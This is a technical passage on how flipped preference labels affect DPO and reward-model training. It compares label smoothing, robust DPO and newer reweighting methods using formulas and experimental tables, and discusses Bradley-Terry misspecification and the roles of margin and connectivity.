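Label smoothing counters overconfident labels by giving a pair that always has the same winner a finite reward gap, 1.39 at f = 0.2. But flipped labels have already shrunk the preference in the data, and smoothing shrinks it further.

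Robust DPO restores the preference on average, but it makes false certainty worse on individual records. Chowdhury and colleagues show that its push is always f/(1 − 2f) stronger than that of ordinary DPO, while label smoothing weakens the push by f. This is the push toward the recorded winner at f = 0.2:

| Reward gap Δ | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
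| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

Under robust DPO, the push never falls below one third, so if a pair appears only once and no similar pair contradicts it, its loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. The correction relies on wrong labels elsewhere in the data to balance the extra push, so it won't help a model that memorises each record separately.

Robust DPO also needs the right flip rate. If the observed win probability is 0.74 and the true flip rate is 0.2, assuming a flip rate of 0.1 gives a corrected win probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Assuming 0.3 gives (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.1, which no finite reward gap can produce, so this overestimate makes the target reward gap infinite again.

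The comparisons alone don't reveal the flip rate. An observed win probability of 0.74 could come from a 0.9 preference with 20% flips, a certain preference with 26% flips, or a 0.74 preference with no flips. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice. Published estimates for real datasets are rough. *PORT* (2026) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of labels in common preference datasets are wrong, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that a reward model's preferences differed from 22.9% of UltraFeedback labels. Some of those differences are errors in the reward model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives newer losses for reward models and DPO that also invert an assumed label-corruption process.

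### Experiments with reversed labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method, robust DPO, on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, which they trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 pairs with a clear winner and flipped 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier then scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Standard DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with flipped labels. With flipped labels, label smoothing scored 0.83, IPO 0.82 and robust DPO 0.99. When the researchers instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and robust training raised it to 0.94.

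Luo and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They used a reward model to compare each trained policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two policies are equally good. Each figure is an average of three runs. Label smoothing and robust DPO both used the true share of labels that the researchers had reversed.

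| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The first three methods finished in the order that the formulas predict. Label smoothing did worse than no correction, and robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance. Robust DPO may not have recovered all of it partly because UltraFeedback already contains errors. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, reversing 20% of all labels at random would bring the total error rate to 26%, and a correction for 20% would be too weak.

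The last two methods estimate which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, one half drops the pair, and 0 reverses the label. The weight stays at 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO estimates whether each label is right, wrong or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

Both methods kept their win rates when researchers reversed 30% of the labels, but apparently without finding most of the errors. RW-DPO lowered the weights of about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the others, so about half of the labels it down-weighted had not been reversed. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance would predict. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers reversed no labels. The gain may therefore come largely from reducing the influence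 of pairs that conflict with the rest of the data, whether or not their labels are wrong.

*PLC-DPO* reports better detection than this. In its own measurement, which covers the whole of training, a reversed label received a higher error score than an unaltered one in 73% of cases. Luo and colleagues measured the corrections with the final model, which may have learned some of the wrong labels by then.

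No method can find every reversed label when each pair has only one label, and a single label gives little evidence about its own accuracy when the reward gap is small. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether a label is reversed, assuming that the true reward gap Δ is known and that reversed and correct labels are equally common. The rate is 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)), which is 44% at a gap of 0.25, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3.

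Other recent experiments found damage that robust methods didn't prevent. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels reversed at random. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 32.1% to 25.1%, and the rate for their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap is easily disturbed, fell from 35.7% to 27.8%. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) also found a marked decline for DPO in safety training with up to 40% of labels reversed. The method that held up best in that study used an outside reward model that had not learned from the reversed labels.

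Corrections for random noise can fail when the errors have a pattern. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, robust DPO reduced the error in the strength of the learned preferences, but when label flips depended on the features, its error in direction was 0.59 radians, the same as ordinary DPO's. Cho and colleagues reversed labels in Pythia-2.8B's training data to favour shorter responses. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than DPO.

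*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gave each pair its own flip probability and flipped the label whenever that probability exceeded a threshold. Some kinds of pair were therefore always mislabeled, a pattern that a single flip rate can't describe. On one measure, Pythia-1B trained with label smoothing scored 99.2 with no labels flipped and 60.9 with 40% flipped. With robust DPO, its score fell from 96.8 to 56.8.

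### What Bradley-Terry training recovers

Flipped labels also violate the Bradley-Terry model that the usual losses assume. In that model, the probabilities for two pairs fix the probability for a third. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, A must beat C with probability 0.778.

Suppose A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, so that A beats C with probability 0.988. Flipping each label with probability 0.2 changes these probabilities to 0.74, 0.74 and 0.79. But rewards that fit the first two would imply that A beats C with probability 0.89, so no set of rewards fits all three.

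Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases, a reward model trained with the usual loss on unlimited data learns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed win probabilities. Closeness is measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence across pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the dataset compares each pair of A, B and C equally often, the closest model gives win probabilities of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.84. The order is right, but each probability is off by about 0.05, and more data won't correct these errors.

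One experiment used artificial preferences among 16 items. One set of preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model and the other did not, but the same Bradley-Terry model was the closest fit to both. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the first set, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the second.

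The theory also gives a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, the reward that training recovers is

r(y) = log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources write y. Pairs with Qwen3 32B's response as the chosen one and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one meet this condition. The recovered reward then measures how much more likely the larger model is to write a response, which is consistent with how poorly that recipe trained reward models in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests. The threshold rule violates the condition, because the chosen response's score limits which responses can be rejected. So does a dataset in which someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

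A reward model can have the right target and still learn it poorly from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues show that accuracy depends on the margin (the true reward gap between responses) and on connectivity (how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in the test). With low connectivity, a model can fit the training comparisons and still be wrong about the test responses.

In a test on real data, researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and measured the models' accuracy on UltraFeedback prompts.

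| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of human preferences, had the smallest margin but beat the two datasets with low connectivity. UltraFeedback, which had a large margin and fairly high connectivity, did best, though it also had the advantage of matching the test prompts. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin, connectivity and prompt match.

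The artificial data gave a cleaner test of margins. The researchers replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. Reward models trained on comparisons from the new scores ordered the items more accurately. The improvement was largest for the pairs that had been closest, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

The threshold rule makes a more extreme change of the same kind. It keeps the order of the ratings and turns every win probability into 0 or 1, so a model can learn the order from fewer records. But if rater noise has reversed a close pair, the rule makes the wrong order just as easy to learn.
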